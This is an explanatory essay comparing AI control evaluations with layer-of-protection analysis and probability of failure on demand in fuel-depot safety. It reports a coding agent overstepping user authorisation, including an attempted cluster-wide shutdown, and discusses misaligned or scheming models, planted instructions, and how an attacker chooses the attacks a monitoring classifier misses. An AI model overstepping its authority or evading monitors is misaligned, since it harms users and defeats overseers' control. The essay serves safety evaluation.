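# AI control safety and usefulness scores compared with probability of failure on demand

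## What control evaluations and protection-layer analysis try to measure

AI control is a branch of AI safety research on safeguards that do not rely on an AI system having good intentions. A control evaluation tests a set of these safeguards and scores it on safety and usefulness. The safety score is the estimated probability that no catastrophe occurs when the AI carries out the strongest attack the testers could find. The usefulness score measures how much useful work the AI does under the same safeguards when it behaves honestly.

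Process-safety engineers, who work on refineries, chemical plants and fuel depots, give each safeguard a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails to act when needed. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method from the 1990s, combines those probabilities into an expected accident frequency, usually per year. The engineers then compare that frequency with the highest one they will accept.

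A probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 means that the safeguards fail on one in a hundred occasions when something happens to go wrong. A safety score of 0.99 also means they fail one time in a hundred, but the count is of attempts by an opponent who has already picked the best attack anyone found. A fuel tank and an AI coding agent show where that difference comes from.

### A fuel tank that may overfill

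Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, analyzes a gasoline tank that ships fill about 50 times a year. Each fill takes 24 hours, and a control room operator uses a level gauge to decide when to stop. Chambers works for the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator to which fuel companies send their safety studies. The tank and figures are typical of the studies he has reviewed over 20 years, but neither he nor the HSE endorses the figures for use elsewhere.

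*Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020), a set of training slides from the control-equipment maker Honeywell, describes a hazard as materials plus conditions. Here, the hazard is a large amount of gasoline in a place where a spark could ignite a cloud of its vapour. This hazard exists before anything goes wrong. Risk, by contrast, combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is.

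An initiating event is a failure or act that starts a sequence leading to an accident unless something stops it. Chambers lists five: the gauge sticks or reads low, staff open the valves to the wrong tank, staff overestimate the free space in the right tank, the ship pumps more than agreed, or the valve at the tank fails open. Staff choose the wrong tank about once in 200 fills, so at 50 fills a year this happens about once every four years. Chambers gives the same frequency for overestimating the free space and for the ship pumping too much. The two equipment faults are far rarer by this estimate, partly because they only matter while the tank is filling. Together, the five events start a sequence towards an overflow about three times every four years.

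Each of those occasions is a demand, meaning that a safeguard has to act or fuel overflows. The Health and Safety Executive's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which the regulator and the industry wrote together, uses the term this way when it says that initiating events "place demands on protection layers". The demand rate is the number of demands per year.

A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop the accident, and this tank has three: an alarm that prompts the control-room operator to act, a second operator who checks the level by separate means, and an automatic trip that shuts off the flow if the level gets too high. Chambers assumes that each fails one time in ten. The overflow frequency is the error frequency multiplied by the layer's probability of failure, so with one layer, a wrong-tank error every four years leads to an overflow every 40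 years. The other layers reduce the frequency further. A layer can be credited this way only if it does not share its failures with the initiating event or the other layers. When the gauge sticks, Chambers gives the alarm no credit because the alarm takes its reading from the gauge.

He also allows for ignition and the weather, since the vapour can collect only when the air is calm enough, which is 3% of the time. He estimates a major explosion about once in 46,000 years.

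A risk budget is the highest accident frequency an organisation accepts, divided among the scenarios that could cause the accident. Chambers allows this scenario one explosion in 10 million years, because the blast could reach people outside the site. The tank exceeds this limit by a factor of about 220, so its owner needs another safeguard that fails no more than once in about 220 demands. Such budgets are stricter when more people could die. On the Health and Safety Executive's matrix for a single scenario, a frequency below one in 100,000 a year is "broadly acceptable" for one death, but for 11 to 50 deaths it must be below one in 10 million a year.

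Chambers modelled his example on a real accident at the Buncefield depot, north of London, where a tank overflowed on 11 December 2005 while a pipeline was filling it. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account from the regulators for major industrial hazards, gives the sequence of events. The gauge display froze at 3.05 am while petrol kept coming in, so none of the three alarms that depended on the gauge could sound. A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves, but it did not work because the contractor had never fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. Petrol began to spill at 5.37 am, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded shortly after six. Over 40 people were injured and nobody died.

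The contractor's staff seem to have left the padlock off because they thought it was there to prevent tampering. The padlock was the only part of the system that anybody associated with an intruder, but its purpose was to stop a lever from dropping.

The overfilling of that tank was accidental, and LOPA as the fuel industry uses it does not account for deliberate overfilling. The Health and Safety Executive's examples of what can cause an overflow do not include sabotage. It sorts the causes into equipment failures; human failures, such as a wrong calculation or a missed alarm; and external events, such as a refinery that keeps pumping after the depot has asked it to stop.

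### A coding agent with a check on its actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an AI model that writes software and runs commands on the user's machine. It used to ask the user before each risky step, and users approved 97% of the requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how, in August 2026, Anthropic made a classifier the default for new sessions on several paid plans. The classifier is a second AI model that reviews riskier actions before they take effect and blocks those it considers dangerous.

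The terms used for the tank apply to the agent with little adjustment. The hazard is the agent's access to files, passwords and shared servers. An initiating event is the agent choosing a harmful command. In one case inside Anthropic, the agent tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and had prepared deletions that would have destroyed other people's running jobs. That command was a demand on the check, which stopped it.

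Demands are harder to count here than for the tank. At Gusto, one of the companies using the feature, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block, but some of those blocks may have been false alarms.

Why would the agent propose such a thing? An earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives four possible reasons:

- The agent is overeager. It understands the goal and goes further than the user would approve.
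- It makes an honest mistake, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy.
- An outsider has planted instructions in something the agent reads.
- The model is misaligned, which means that it is pursuing a goal of its own.

Overeagerness and honest mistakes resemble the wrong-tank error in that they happen at some rate, which an analyst with enough records could estimate. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to these two because it had examples of them from its own testing. Planted instructions come from an opponent outside the machine. Misalignment has no counterpart at the fuel depot. At the time of the post, Anthropic did not see misalignment in practice, though it evaluated every released model for this.

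### Assuming hostility without alleging it

Control evaluations test what would happen if the AI were hostile. Running one doesn't accuse the AI of hostility, just as a bank can audit its cashiers without accusing any of them of theft.

Google DeepMind takes the same position in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Its first line of defence is to train an aligned model. The second is meant to prevent severe harm "even if the model is misaligned", so a test of the second line would have very little value if it relied on the first working.

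The assumption also means that the developer doesn't have to establish whether the model is trustworthy, which nobody can yet do well. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) discuss how a developer might argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One way is to show that the system is trustworthy, which requires ruling out a model that behaves well while it waits for a good opportunity to misbehave. They think this will probably take fundamental research advances. A control argument instead "conservatively" assumes that some models and users pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe, and tries to show that the safeguards hold anyway.

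The red team, a group that plays the adversary on the developer's behalf, works out what that best strategy would be. In a control evaluation, it looks for an attack policy, which is a rule for how a hostile AI would behave in every situation it meets, including those in which it would simply do the work.

The result depends heavily on how good the red team is. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) lists conditions for treating a red team as a fair stand-in for real adversaries. The developer hires people with a record of getting past technical safeguards, pays them large sums when they succeed, and makes sure they have no competing incentive. They get at least as much access and information as the adversary would have. The adversaries in that case are novice humans, and it is easy to give a red team more resources than a novice has. Showing that a red team can match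 a capable AI is harder. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy, so the developer has to argue that it is competitive enough. If it overlooks the best attack, the safety score comes out too high. Protection-layer analysis of a fuel depot doesn't have this problem, because equipment such as a padlock has no strategy to anticipate.

Testers must also decide what counts as a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues use the word for devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Because a test can't be allowed to cause such harm, they have developers break catastrophe down into concrete outcomes, such as a copy of the model leaving the company's servers.

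Testers of the coding agent could define failure using the 0-to-10 scale that Anthropic used to grade harm in real sessions. A 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 is company-wide, irreversible damage such as leaking all of a company's source code. Two testers can correctly report different safety scores for the same safeguards if one counts harm rated 7 or higher as a failure and the other counts only harm rated 10.

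### What the failure rate is a rate of

Anthropic has published several miss rates for the check on its coding agent, each the share of dangerous actions that got through. The first two below come from the engineering post and the other two from the later announcement, so the classifier was not the same for all four.

| What the check faced | Number of cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions in which the agent overstepped the user's request | 52 | 17% |
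| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from a study of human approvers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a safety company, after Anthropic had strengthened the check | not given | 7% |

An engineer looking for a PFD for this check would not know which row to use. The 17% figure looks closest because it comes from actions the agent really took, and Anthropic calls it "the honest number", but it is based on about nine misses. The 7% figure comes from attacks designed to find the classifier's weak points, and Anthropic warns against treating it as the miss rate on real traffic.

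A test against attacks does not necessarily give an upper bound on the failure rate for accidents. In this table, the adversarial failure rate is lower than the rate for ordinary overreach by an agent that was trying to help. The check missed this overreach mostly because it misjudged what the user had authorised, though the change of classifier may explain part of the gap.

The 7% is an average over a collection of attacks, so it isn't a safety score either. An average is the right summary only if nobody is choosing among the attacks. Suppose a check reliably misses seven particular attacks out of a hundred. An agent that stumbles into one of the hundred at random gets through 7% of the time, but an opponent who knows which seven work gets through every time. The probability of failure rises from 0.07 to 1 with the same check and the same attacks. A PFD describes accidental failures, such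 as a gauge sticking, whereas a safety score describes performance against a deliberate opponent, to the extent that the red team managed to imitate one.

Some papers already express limits on AI risk as a probability over a period of time, like the tank's target. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch a safety case in which the risk is unacceptable if the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in 10 million a year or higher. This purely illustrative threshold is the same number as the tank's target, but it applies to a far worse event. Clymer and colleagues give an example threshold of 0.1% over a deployment window, the period for which the developer has permission to run the system.

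Both limits apply to catastrophes that actually happen, however they begin. The tank's calculation can be compared with such a limit because it starts from 50 fills a year and the errors people make during them. The safety score is a conditional risk, calculated on the assumption that an attack takes place, and it includes nothing that corresponds to the 50 fills.

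## Probability of failure on demand and how a layer earns credit

The overflow calculation for the gasoline tank assumed that each layer fails one time in ten. Engineers get such figures from a calculation or from a table. The calculation is simplest for a single piece of equipment tested at regular intervals.

### Averaging over the time between tests

A switch that should shut off the flow when the fuel level gets too high sits idle for months, so if it breaks, nobody notices until the next test or the next overfill. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010) call this a dangerous undetected failure in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. They count it separately from dangerous failures that the equipment's self-test detects and from faults that trip the switch when nothing is wrong.

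The PFD depends on how often dangerous undetected failures happen and how long they stay hidden. Let λ be the number of these failures per year and T the time between tests, in years. Assume that λ is constant, that each test finds any fault present, and that a technician repairs it at once.

1. Just after a test the switch works, so the probability that it is broken is zero.
2. At time t after the test, the probability is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt as long as λt is small.
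3. Just before the next test, the probability has climbed to about λT. The test brings it back to zero and the climb starts again.
4. An accidental overfill can come at any point in the interval, so the engineer takes the average height of a straight line running from 0 to λT. That is half of λT.

A fault that appears at a random moment between tests stays hidden for half the test interval T on average, so PFD = λT/2.

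With 0.02 failures a year and one test a year, the PFD is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01. If the owner tests the same switch every six months, the PFD falls to 0.005, because it depends as much on the maintenance schedule as on the hardware.

The day before the yearly test, the probability of failure is 0.02, twice the average. Hauge and colleagues point out that equipment can meet a limit on average and still exceed it late in the test interval. Engineers accept this because accidental overfills occur independently of the test schedule. Someone who wanted to cause an overflow and knew the schedule would wait until the last day, so the relevant probability of failure would be 0.02.

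Real tests also miss some faults. A technician may test a gas detector by feeding gas through a special port and never learn that dirt has blocked the main openings. A valve may close perfectly in a test but lack the force to close against full process pressure. Hauge and colleagues add a separate probability for faults like these, which more frequent testing of the same kind does not reduce. If that probability were 0.005, the switch would fail 1.5% of the time with yearly tests, and even daily tests could not bring the failure rate below 0.5%.

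(All this is for equipment that rarely has to act. Where demands come more than about once a year, engineers generally use the failure rate itself.)

### Four bands of reliability

An automatic shut-off usually has a sensor, a logic unit that processes its reading, and a valve. International standards sort such functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by average PFD. *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) lists the bands alongside the risk reduction factor, which is 1 divided by the PFD. The last column below shows the share of demands on which the function works for each band.

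| SIL | Average PFD | Risk reduction factor | Works on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 90% to 99% |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 99% to 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 99.9% to 99.99% |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 99.99% to 99.999% |

A SIL applies only to a whole safety function, so the switch with a PFD of 0.01 has no SIL of its own, though a whole function with that PFD would be on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2008), an Indian edition of the international guidance, explains that a sensor has no SIL outside the function it serves. It also allows no claimed PFD below 0.00001 for a single function. An engineer may calculate a lower PFD from the hardware failure rates, but the standard presumes that design mistakes, and causes that disable several parts together,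 will keep the real figure higher.

Few functions need the upper levels. Foord and colleagues report that of 300 functions on a reasonably typical offshore gas platform, 281 needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2.

### A worked calculation for the tank

Here is a LOPA for the tank, with round numbers in place of measured ones.

Suppose the level gauge fails 0.1 times a year in a way that lets a fill continue too long. That is close to the lowest rate an owner may claim, because the Health and Safety Executive allows no figure below one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours (a little over 11 years) for an ordinary control system. Two layers can still prevent an overflow. One is an alarm with its own sensor, which prompts an operator to stop the fill. The other is an automatic shut-off with its own sensor and valve.

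| Event | Figure | Frequency so far |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge fails and the fill runs on | 0.1 a year | Once in 10 years |
| The operator does not stop the fill after the alarm | 0.1 | Once in 100 years |
| The automatic shut-off fails | 0.01 | Once in 10,000 years |

The calculation is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 overflows a year. With round powers of ten, the analyst only has to add the exponents. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, complain about companies that use software for a "1+1+2=4 calculation", which is the same addition as here. Bridges and Dowell are two of LOPA's originators and were principal authors of its first textbook, published in 2001.

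Suppose the owner will accept an overflow only once in 100,000 years. The tank overflows ten times too often. To size the missing layer, Foord and colleagues divide the target by the calculated frequency, which gives 0.00001 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.1. The owner therefore needs a third layer that fails no more than one time in ten. A second automatic shut-off at SIL 1 would be enough, provided it shares no parts with the first.

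The owner may not be able to save the money by testing the existing shut-off more often, because its PFD would have to fall from 0.01 to 0.001. If the shut-off fails 0.02 times a year, the formula requires a test about every five weeks. Foord and colleagues say that three to six months is often the shortest interval a plant can manage, and testing every three months only lowers the PFD to 0.0025. Making the gauge more reliable wouldn't earn much more credit either, because of the limit on what an owner may claim for an ordinary control system.

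*Application of LOPA and SIL Assessment to a New COMAH Plant* (Mullins, 2009) applies the same division to a real plant that recovers flammable gas, where air leaking in could cause an explosion. Mullins starts from one leak in 100 years, then multiplies by 0.01 for the chance that the explosion panels fail and by 0.1 for the chance that workers are nearby. The result is one in 100,000 a year against a target of one in a million, so the oxygen monitors need a PFD of 0.1, the same as the tank's missing layer.

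Mullins labels the 0.01 for the panels an assumption and gives it in units of "per year", although the calculation only works if it is a probability. Bridges and colleagues warn about this mistake. A LOPA calculation can contain only one frequency, that of the initiating event, because multiplying by a second would give an answer in units of per year squared.

The full analysis adds up the results for every initiating event, so the total leaves out any event the analyst forgets, with no sign that it is missing. The Health and Safety Executive's guidance cites a review of fuel-site studies that had incomplete lists of initiating events. Those studies may therefore have underestimated how often the layers would have to act.

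### What a layer must do to get credit

The Health and Safety Executive asks that a layer be effective, independent and auditable before an analyst multiplies by its PFD.

To be effective, a layer has to detect the problem, decide what to do, and do it in time. A high-level alarm is only part of a layer, which also needs an operator who hears it, enough time to react, and a valve that closes. Effectiveness also depends on the type of accident. The wall around a fuel tank can keep spilled gasoline out of the groundwater, but the analyst gives it no credit against an explosion because the vapour cloud forms anyway. The Bureau of Indian Standards gives the example of a vessel with one shut-off triggered by high pressure and another by high liquid level. Both would eventually stop the process, but by the time the level sensor reacts, the pressure may already have passed what the vessel can take.

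Independence is harder to judge for people than for equipment. The Health and Safety Executive says an operator whose gauge has failed may still get credit for responding to a separate alarm. The credit is doubtful if the problem began when that operator forgot to stop the fill, because whatever caused that lapse may also cause the operator to miss the alarm. Bridges and colleagues are stricter and allow the analyst to count any one work group, such as a shift, only once per scenario. The original overflow calculation for the tank counted both an operator's response to an alarm and a second operator's check. If both operators work on the same shift, this rule removes one of those credits, and the estimated frequency rises tenfold in each scenario where the analyst had counted both.

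A layer also earns credit only if someone keeps it working and can prove it. Bridges and colleagues give no credit to a layer that the owner maintains too poorly to achieve its PFD. A site's own records also take priority over industry figures. If staff find the same relief valve damaged every time they take it out, the average for relief valves elsewhere doesn't apply to it. Most of the companies that Bridges and colleagues deal with know that equipment needs a testing programme, but most have no such programme for how people respond to critical alarms.

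Partly for that reason, operators get very little credit. The Bureau of Indian Standards lets an analyst divide the risk by up to ten for an alarm and the person who answers it. To claim more, the company has to bring the whole arrangement, including the human response, up to the standard for instrumented systems. Mullins uses 0.1 as a generic figure for any human action, so the 0.1 for the tank's operator comes from convention rather than from timing an operator.

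### Where the numbers go wrong

Bridges and colleagues say a major problem is that analysts pick values from a list and never check that their own equipment achieves them. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls in the Application of Layer of Protection Analysis* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) reports plenty of this in the studies that British fuel depots sent to the regulator after the Buncefield explosion. Several studies used a human error probability of 0.001 on the grounds that it was the middle of a range in a published table. The regulator's specialists considered this a very low error rate that would need strong evidence, such as training records and past performance. One engineer did not know where his company's error probabilities had come from, only that the company had always used them.

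Looking the number up in a second source may not help, because handbooks copy from each other. Chambers and Pearson suggest treating the same value in two sources as a sign that one copied it from the other.

Some values are sound but apply to something else. Several depots took their probability of vapour cloud ignition from a report on offshore blowouts. Others used a manufacturer's failure rate for a radar level sensor as if it covered the entire gauging system, including its setup and the person reading it. Hauge and colleagues say that the failure rates plants record are often at least ten times higher than manufacturers predicted. One reason is that manufacturers leave out failures that arise in operation, which they don't regard as their responsibility.

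Bridges and colleagues say that analysts draw the boundary of a layer too tightly. A useful PFD has to cover everything that could stop the layer from working, including a technician leaving it switched off after maintenance or miscalibrating all its sensors in the same way. The standards for instrumented systems draw the boundary around the instruments. According to the originators, this can make a function look like SIL 3 on paper when the installed one performs at SIL 1, about a 100-fold difference in PFD.

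Bridges and colleagues have a similar complaint about discounts for timing. The tank is filling for only about 14% of the year. Counting just 14% of gauge failures is fair only if somebody confirms before each fill that the gauge works, because a gauge that breaks while the tank is idle is still broken when the next fill starts. The Health and Safety Executive permits such discounts with caution, but Bridges and colleagues would rather drop them because analysts almost always get them wrong.

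In the originators' experience, companies tend to overestimate risk and then buy equipment they don't need. For instance, they may assume that a vessel will burst as soon as the pressure passes the relief valve's setting, even though its makers tested it well above that. Analysts can also underestimate risk, as they did with the kind of accident that happened at Buncefield. Before 2005, most would have expected an overfilled gasoline tank to cause a pool fire, and they would have set a far looser target than a huge explosion calls for.

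### The relief valve and the closed pipe

The best numbers on tight boundaries are for relief valves. A relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high and lets some of the contents escape. Many have a manual valve in the pipe before or after them, so that maintenance staff can isolate the relief valve for repair. If someone forgets to reopen the manual valve, the relief valve can't relieve the pressure, even if it is in perfect condition.

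Bridges and colleagues report the results of studies that several companies did at their own sites. The relief valves had a PFD between 0.001 and 0.02. The probability that someone had left a manual valve closed was between 0.01 and 0.04, even with a tag marking the valve as sealed open.

Adding the PFDs of the relief valve and the pipe gives the approximate PFD of the whole layer, which is 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011 at best and 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06 at worst. An analyst who counted only the best relief valve would claim 0.001, understating the layer's PFD by a factor of at least 11. In the best case, a better relief valve would barely lower the total, because the pipe contributes 0.01 of the 0.011.

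In response, the committee behind a 2015 guidebook on protection layers set a rule that a relief valve with a manual valve in its path gets a PFD of 0.1 until an independent audit proves that staff leave the path closed less than 0.5% of the time. The site can also make it harder to leave the path closed, for instance with a key system that prevents start-up until the path is open. Even the worst combination in the data, 0.06, is better than 0.1, so the rule is harsh on most of the sites that supplied the figures. That seems reasonable for a site that has not checked. Bridges and colleagues don't give sample sizes, and other sites could be worse than 0.04.

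The published miss rates for the classifier that checks Anthropic's coding agent cover only actions the classifier reviewed, so they are like the figures for the relief valve alone. An analyst would also want to know how often the classifier is off and how often a dangerous action takes a route it doesn't review.

### Accurate to a factor of ten

LOPA is meant to be accurate only to the nearest power of ten. Bridges and colleagues say that any single input is typically uncertain by a factor of ten in each direction. They give the example of a component whose recorded PFD ranges from 0.001 to 0.1 with a mean of 0.008. They would write this as 10^(−2±1), or about one in a hundred, give or take a factor of ten, because 0.008 implies more precision than anyone has.

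The originators doubt that errors in the listed values cancel out when an analyst multiplies several of them. The same managers and maintenance crews look after every layer on a site, so if one layer is worse than its listed value, the others probably are too.

Bridges and colleagues test this kind of calculation against the record of nuclear power. By their account, operators had to show a meltdown risk of one in a million per reactor per year to get a licence, and hundreds of analyses arrived at that figure. Reactors have since run for about 9,000 reactor-years, in which that rate would predict 0.009 meltdowns. Bridges and colleagues count eight, three of them unpublished. Readers can't check those three, but the other five alone put the real rate at over 500 times the prediction.

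From this they conclude that a calculated risk below one in 10,000 a year is "meaningless", because mistakes by the people who run and maintain the plant will outweigh everything in the calculation. They admit that they can't prove how fast the uncertainty grows, so the exact cut-off is a judgement. If they are roughly right, though, a lot of common practice is in doubt. The worked example for the tank gives a risk of one in 10,000, which is at their limit, and its target is below that limit. The original tank calculation has a target of one explosion in 10 million years, which is a thousand times smaller than the smallest risk they think anyone can meaningfully calculate.

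Bridges and colleagues still advise engineers to trust LOPA's comparison between two designs, though not the numbers themselves, and Hauge and colleagues say much the same about reliability calculations in general. The way companies set their targets also partly offsets errors in the listed values. Most companies set their targets by running LOPA or something like it on plants that experts already considered safe enough, so if the listed values are too optimistic, the targets are too strict by a similar amount. A figure from some other kind of test, such as a safety score for an AI system, would not have this advantage.

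Safety scores are also given as percentages, which hide the differences that LOPA measures. If two sets of safeguards score 97% and 98%, their failure probabilities are 0.03 and 0.02. Both are well inside the SIL 1 band, so LOPA would hardly distinguish them. Even a rise from 91% to 98% stays within that band, but a one-point rise from 98.5% to 99.5% crosses into SIL 2.

A tester who runs 10,000 trials may know the failure rate in those trials to a fraction of a percentage point. LOPA's factor of ten covers the separate uncertainty about whether a rate measured elsewhere will hold on this site with these staff. For a PFD of 0.03, it gives a range from 0.003 to 0.3, equivalent to scores from 99.7% down to 70%. An analyst who treated the two AI safeguards as cautiously as the relief valve would enter a PFD of 0.1 for both.

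## The safety score against the strongest attack, and how it differs from an average

A safety score of 97% gives a failure probability of 0.03, but this isn't a probability of failure on demand (PFD), because it comes only from the attack policy that does best against the safeguards. How well the safeguards handle weaker attacks doesn't affect the score.

### The definition, term by term

Let M stand for the safeguards, a for an attack policy, and A for the set of attack policies open to the AI. The safety score S is

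S = min over a in A of P(no catastrophe | the AI follows a, under M)

In other words, take each attack policy, find the probability that no catastrophe occurs, and keep the lowest.

M is all the safeguards meant to prevent the AI from causing the harm. For a coding agent, M might consist of the classifier that reviews its actions, the limits on which servers it can reach, the people who look at flagged commands, and what those people do when they find a problem. M stays the same throughout the calculation, so replacing the classifier with a newer one creates a new M with its own score.

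The formula contains a probability because the same attack against the same safeguards can succeed on one run and fail on another. The AI's output is partly random, the tasks vary, and a reviewer who reads one action in fifty may or may not pick the harmful one.

Suppose a red team tries three attack policies against the same safeguards, which prevent a catastrophe 99%, 96% and 80% of the time. The safety score is 0.8, the success rate against the strongest attack, rather than the mean of about 0.92. Adding a fourth attack can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. The set of attack policies, A, should contain every policy the AI could carry out, not just the ones the red team thought of.

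Because the developer settles on M first, the red team can pick the attack that suits it. An attack that works against this developer's safeguards sets the score even if it fails against every other company's.

Published control evaluations generally report a safety score and a usefulness score. The safety score is usually the share of test runs in which the safeguards prevented a specified harm while the AI followed the strongest attack found.

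### One score for all the safeguards, given an attack

The formula does not depend on how likely the AI is to attack. The same safeguards get the same score with two models that could carry out the same attacks, even if one has a one-in-ten chance of being hostile and the other has a one-in-a-million chance.

A PFD is also conditional, since it assumes that a demand has occurred, but LOPA pairs it with an estimate of how often demands occur.

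An engineer gives each of the tank's protective layers its own PFD and then combines them, whereas the safety score measures all the safeguards together. In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of how a hypothetical developer might argue that a very capable model was safe to deploy. In the first, the developer tests several claims about individual detection methods, then runs a separate contest between attackers and defenders to check the safety procedures as a whole. The result of such a contest already includes any weakness that the safeguards share, so the testers don't have to multiply separate probabilities. But a score of 0.97 doesn't show whether the classifier or the human reviewers contributed more to safety. If the developer wants to drop one of them to save money, the testers have to evaluate the remaining safeguards again.

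It isn't always obvious how much "the whole" should include. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a company that runs millions of copies of a model and has staff review flagged outputs. They suggest starting with a small part, such as one AI agent and the classifier that monitors it, and estimating the risk that it causes a catastrophe on its own. The developer then looks for harm that could occur only if several parts interact. A safety score for one agent and its classifier covers only the first step.

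### A probability per what?

Safety targets in other industries have units, and *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) mentions two examples. Software that flies an airliner must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour. The protection system software for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England had a required PFD of one in 10,000, but the regulator later accepted one in 1,000.

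The aircraft software works continuously, while the reactor protection system only has to act when the reactor gets into a dangerous state. If that happened once a year, a PFD of 0.0001 would mean about one failure in 90 million hours. The original reactor target would then be only about 11 times looser than the aircraft target, rather than the 100,000 times you get by comparing the two numbers without their units.

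A safety score needs a unit, because "the safeguards hold 99% of the time" could refer to one action, one task, a whole deployment or a year.

Suppose the safety score is 0.99 per task and a deployment has 10,000 tasks. If the AI attacks in only one task, the score for the deployment is also 0.99. If it attacks in 100 tasks and the outcomes are independent, the probability that the safeguards hold every time is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37. That figure may be wrong, because the developer might withdraw the model after catching it once. Converting a score per task into a score per deployment therefore requires assumptions about how often the AI attacks and what people do when they notice.

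The unit being scored has to be long enough to contain a whole attack, or the score can leave out some attacks altogether. Anthropic's sketches include the threat that a model used throughout an organisation causes a bad outcome "over the course of many separate interactions". No single action in such an attack has to be catastrophic, so the safety score per action could be close to 1 even if the score for the whole deployment was poor.

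Clymer and colleagues use the deployment window as their unit, and a developer who wants a longer window needs a new assessment. This seems the most useful unit for deployment decisions, because the score then covers the same period as the permission to deploy. A score per action is easier to measure and is fine for comparing two classifiers on the same actions.

Littlewood and colleagues handle the problem of length by treating a demand as a complete course of events. For a reactor, one demand is the whole sequence of temperatures, pressures and flow rates as the plant gets into trouble, rather than a single reading. The same approach works for an AI system if one demand stands for an attempt to cause harm, from the first step to the last.

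### The same list of demands, averaged or searched

For each kind of demand x, let f(x) be the probability that the safeguards fail when a demand of that kind occurs, and let p(x) be the share of demands that are of that kind. The shares add up to 1, and together they form the demand profile.

The PFD is the average of f(x), weighted by how often each kind occurs:

PFD = sum over x of p(x) × f(x)

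The worst case is the largest f(x) on the list. If every failure counts as a catastrophe, and a hostile AI can produce any kind of demand it likes, then

S = 1 − (largest f(x))

The second formula does not include the demand profile, because the attacker can bring about the worst kind of demand even if it would normally occur only once in a thousand years.

An attacker could also choose at random among several kinds of demand, but the result is a weighted average of their failure probabilities. This can't exceed the largest of them, so the attacker gains nothing in this model by mixing. An attack policy is in effect a demand profile that the attacker chooses, and the most harmful profile puts all its weight on the kind of demand with the highest failure probability. The PFD and the safety score can therefore use the same f(x), but for the safety score the attacker sets the weights.

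### Where f(x) comes from

The function f(x) comes from research on whether several computer programs are safer than one. The NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) studies systems in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the computer acts on the majority result. Using the majority result helps less if the programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

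Eckhardt and Lee describe that tendency by imagining a large population of programmers who could have written the program. They define θ(x) as the proportion of this population whose programs would give a wrong output on input x. The usage distribution gives the probability of each input in use. The average of θ(x), weighted by the usage distribution, is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input. This is the formula for the PFD, with θ in place of f.

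Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ(x), so they assumed a pattern they thought reasonable for real applications. In this pattern, all the programs are correct on almost 99% of inputs, and 10% of the programs fail on the hardest inputs, which occur once in 100,000 inputs. The average failure probability is about 0.0002.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one team and easy for another. It also showed that choosing an input and choosing a program have matching roles in the mathematics.

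Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the original model with a made-up example. There are five possible demands and four programs that a team might write, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. On the fourth demand, the first three programs fail and the last one works, so the probability of failure on that demand is 10% + 20% + 40% = 70%.

| Demand | Share of demands, p(x) | Failure probability, f(x) | p(x) × f(x) |
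|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.6 | 0.0024 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.7 | 0.00315 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.3 | 0.00015 |
| All | 1 | | 0.0058 |

The average probability of failure is 0.0058, so an owner who knows nothing about an attacker's plans would expect about six failures in a thousand demands. An attacker who can choose the demand would pick the fourth, which is the worst case, and succeed 70% of the time.

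The 70% figure applies to an attacker who knows how programmers tend to go wrong but hasn't seen the program. Each of the four programs either always fails or always works on a given demand, and each fails on at least one. An attacker who has the program can choose a demand it fails on and succeed every time. This holds even for the best of the four, which fails only on the fifth demand and has a PFD of 0.0005.

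So f(x) depends on what the attacker knows as well as on the safeguards.

Researchers still score software by its average failure rate. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) tests whether pairs of programs are more reliable than single ones. It treats all test cases as equally likely, a demand profile chosen for convenience. The lowest nonzero failure rate for a single program in this study is one in 5,000, which means it fails on one test case. That is a PFD of 0.0002, which would be good enough for SIL 3. But if the program reacts the same way each time, an opponent who knows the failing case can make it fail at will.

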